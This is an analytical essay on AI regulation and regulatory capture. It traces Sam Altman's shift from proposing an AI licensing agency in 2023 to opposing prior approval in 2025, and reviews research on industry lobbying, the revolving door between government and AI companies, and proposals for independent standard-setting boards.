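Altman says he changed his view because he learned more. He told the Commerce Committee that OpenAI staff joke about a new product being a great thing "not available in the EU" because of the long process there. He also thought America's lead over China was small. Neither worry was entirely new. When Welch asked in 2023 what could go wrong with an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American companies down and let China or someone else get ahead. He may simply have come to give that danger more weight.

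The timing offers some support for this. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman still recommended an international agency for the most powerful systems, though he said he was nervous about regulatory overreach. OpenAI publicly opposed the California bill that August, before Trump's election made resisting binding rules the safer position in Washington.

Altman's change of position was still convenient for him. In 2023 senators of both parties were asking for an agency, and he proposed one. In 2025 he faced a chairman who thought such ideas foolish, and he needed the government's help with power supplies and permits for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project he had announced alongside Trump. By June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and a regulator able to block its next model would have been a serious risk for investors.

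Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also changed course. When he testified to Blumenthal and Hawley in September 2023, he supported licensing for advanced AI in high-risk uses. Sitting beside Altman in 2025, he agreed with Altman and warned that "preapproval requirements" would slow innovation. The two executives could have learned the same lesson independently, but both had also adjusted to the new government, and their companies were close partners.

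Altman's forecasts are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with a simple change of judgement. In 2023 he wanted licensing for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, which he told Hirono might take a long time. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee in a written statement that he was confident OpenAI would reach that milestone during Trump's presidency. By his own account, the systems he had wanted to license were less than four years away when he called prior approval disastrous. He could have argued that licensing no longer suited those systems, or that the danger was smaller than he had thought, but he told the senators only that regulation could go too far.

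## Whether the AI industry was shaping its own regulation

When Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, many critics suspected that he wanted to shut out OpenAI's competitors. Research since then suggests that AI companies have worked hard to influence regulation, but mostly to weaken it. Kennedy's question raised the separate, less discussed problem that many of the people who know enough to run an AI regulator have ties to the companies it would regulate.

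### Stigler's theory of capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Many people had assumed that governments imposed regulation on unwilling companies to protect the public.

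Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. A government can forbid newcomers to enter a business, which no company can do. Established companies gain from such a ban because they can charge more, and they can reward politicians with votes and money. Customers lose, but each loses so little that hardly anyone fights it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

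Later scholars widened the theory. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, say that capture requires a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Under this definition, a company can also capture a regulator by lobbying successfully for weak rules. Lobbying successfully for a good rule is not capture, so OpenAI's support for licensing is weak evidence of capture by itself.

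An industry can capture a regulator through rules that cost small companies more than the leading ones, or through the regulator's staff. Officials from the industry may share its assumptions, and those who hope to work there later may be lenient toward a future employer. Kennedy had asked about the staff, but most criticism of Altman was about the rules.

### What the senators and witnesses said about capture

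Altman told Welch that one danger of an agency was a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Marcus then called this problem regulatory capture. He feared that the government would appear to act while doing little except "keep out the little players". Altman was either candid or shrewd to raise the problem before Marcus did, since critics accused him of seeking that outcome.

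Blumenthal also worried that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger", but he said more about whether an agency could keep up with the companies. He had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and he said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation.

Hawley thought industries had been capturing their regulators for 100 years, so he wanted Congress to create a federal right to sue over harm from generative AI. Courts would be harder for companies to capture because there would be no single office to win over. Marcus objected that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that a case can take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it was. Altman seemed puzzled by the proposal because he thought people could already sue OpenAI.

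Cory Booker asked Altman whether he was concerned about a few rich companies having the power to influence Washington. Booker said government already tips the scales, which is why a Twinkie costs less than an apple. Altman said he had "huge concerns" and wanted "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". Earlier, though, he had told Booker that having only a few leading developers brought benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer to watch. That is a fair point about supervision, but it also gives a regulator a reason to be comfortable with an oligopoly.

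The hearing was not hostile, though. Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and said he believed in Altman's values. Blumenthal said many industries support rules in general and then oppose every specific rule, but he sensed that these witnesses were "genuine and authentic". Even Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, said Altman's sincerity was obvious from there.

The friendliness drew criticism, and Gizmodo complained that Congress had given Altman "a big kiss". The dinner the night before was criticized too. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, the future Speaker, had hosted about 60 House members to hear Altman speak and see ChatGPT demonstrated. OpenAI's critics probably could not have drawn as many members. The dinner was not improper, and the members had a lot to learn, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed listed "salon dinners" among the ways AI companies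 lobby. Status also came up in seven of the 17 interviews, and one expert thought officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

### Whether a licence would have protected OpenAI

Several critics took up Stigler's argument within months. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who had backed Uber, built a September 2023 talk around the slogan "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent". Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

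In their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that training was becoming too cheap for a government to police. They also thought licences would concentrate the market in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could appear in products everywhere.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture, because the accusers have interests of their own. LeCun's employer released models for anyone to download, and Gurley and Ng both invested in startups. The accusation may still be right, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who had no comparable stake, reached a similar conclusion.

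A licence could favour large companies if it cost every holder, say, $10 million a year in tests, audits and staff.

| Company (illustrative) | Yearly revenue | Cost of the licence | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer above the threshold | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
| Small developer above the threshold | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Small developer below the threshold | $20 million | Nothing | 0% |

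Altman's answer to the critics was his exemption for models below the threshold, shown in the last row. An economist at a think tank similarly told Wei and colleagues that worries about barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The licence would add only 1% to the bill for a newcomer able to raise $1 billion for a training run, so revenue is a poor measure of what a well-funded startup can afford.

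The example leaves out several costs. Waiting months for a licence could hurt a company with one product far more than the fee would. A developer just under the threshold might limit its models to stay there. The threshold could also later fall and cover smaller developers. The table also leaves out the benefit of any accident the licence might prevent.

The exemption does not fully address LeCun and Ng's objection either, because some open models are large. Once a developer has published a model for download, it cannot recall the copies if the government withdraws the model's licence. A cautious agency might therefore have refused to license large open models, which would have hurt Meta, a company much bigger than OpenAI. Altman's plan would probably have spared most startups, but it could have removed an important source of competition by keeping large open models off the market.

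Nobody has shown that Altman proposed licensing to protect OpenAI. His later opposition to prior approval makes it less likely that he saw licensing as dependable protection for the company, though he may only have decided that the protection no longer outweighed the drawbacks.

### Officials with ties to the industry

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a lack of knowledge leads to regulatory capture, because policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Kennedy followed this pattern when he opened by remarking on Congress's ignorance and went on to ask who could run an agency. Altman's offer to send names would have given OpenAI some say in choosing its own regulator, even if nobody on the list had worked there.

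One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared the AI industry to nuclear power in the 1950s, saying there were few credible leaders who neither worked in the industry already nor would want a job there after leaving government. Other interviewees did not think the revolving door mattered much yet. A rule against hiring anyone with industry ties would avoid this conflict of interest, but it would leave an agency open to Blumenthal's objection that the companies' scientists would outclass it.

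Paul Christiano's career illustrates the trade-off. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop the technique of training them on human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, much like the test Altman described to Kennedy. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Few people were better qualified, but he had worked for one leading developer and, until that month, had been a trustee of the body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The institute tested models with developers' agreement and could not block their release, so any bias would have mattered less there than at a licensing agency.

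David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had financial ties to the industry. He became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and received ethics waivers that let him work on policy while keeping some investments. That November, the *New York Times* reported that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with some connection to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. He brought knowledge of the business rather than of safety testing, and he has generally argued for fewer rules, so his critics fear that he will weaken regulation rather than use it to keep competitors out.

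People also move from government to industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the French startup Mistral from some requirements. Wei and colleagues call him a co-founder of Mistral, while *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls him a shareholder and adviser. In Washington, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

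### Evidence that companies influenced the rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They gave the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

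Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said that AI developers had no interest in this yet because they had not made AI profitable, a reason that looks weaker now. Most did not think that American policy was already captured. The sample was small and partly made up of people the researchers could easily reach. Because the study recorded opinions, it is better evidence of what informed outsiders worried about than of what companies achieved.

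OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the experts' main worry. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that *TIME* obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page paper that September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's model, was not "a high-risk system" in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. A high-risk label would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

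OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to some systems whose text or images seemed human-made. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and put lighter duties on the developers of large general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

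It is unclear how much OpenAI's paper mattered, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. The paper did not flatly contradict Altman's Senate testimony, because OpenAI wanted to keep its existing systems out of the strictest category in Brussels, and his licensing plan would also have exempted them. Still, senators who heard him ask for regulation would have learned something from the paper, which *TIME* published five weeks after the hearing.

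*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that public comments alone give industry control over AI regulation. The study examined whether companies overwhelmed officials with technical material, using the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not cover private meetings or test whether agencies changed their rules in response to comments.

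Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to contentious readings of existing law, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Altman used versions of the first and last before the Senate in 2025. Such arguments can be sound even if a company benefits from them. The researchers also acknowledge that their count does not measure how common capture is.

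The AI industry's lobbying has grown quickly, though spending figures measure effort rather than results. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI's own federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

Election spending has been much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a new political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

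### The accusation in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the main target of the charge that Altman faced in 2023. In July Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He was objecting to claims that Chinese open models were tainted by stolen intellectual property, because he thought the claims would discourage American developers from building on those models. In September, when AI executives called for a slowdown, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Two months later he dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture".

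One answer to Sacks's September question is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, so it may sincerely want a law that binds everyone. But such a law could also preserve the companies' ranking at the time it passed. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic could not afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue kept accelerating. That gives Anthropic a motive, but whether the plan would preserve that ranking depends on how it treated companies trying to catch up. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

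Other critics of the labs wanted regulation, but not the labs' version of it. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called him a fool for saying so, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) proposed a way to keep both AI companies and the president from controlling the rules. He wrote that *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, had put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under White House control. If so, the president could fire the head of a new AI agency at will, and a company could capture the agency by winning over the White House.

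Gadinis wanted an independent board to write safety standards and outside auditors to check that each lab followed them. He modeled this on international accounting, where the profession set up its own standards committee in 1973. The committee remained "a club" until American regulators refused to recognize its rules. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

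This would address the staffing problem better than Altman's offer to recommend people, because experts could come from the industry but would have to cut their ties to it. It would not guarantee tough standards, though. Gadinis noted approvingly that the EU's AI Act had copied the companies' own safety systems "almost intact", but a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this, since a law based on their existing practices costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

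An independent board can also give way to political pressure. In the early 1990s the American accounting board, which Gadinis said had the same design, planned to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Technology companies lobbied hard against the plan, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it. The board backed down and did not adopt the requirement until 2004.
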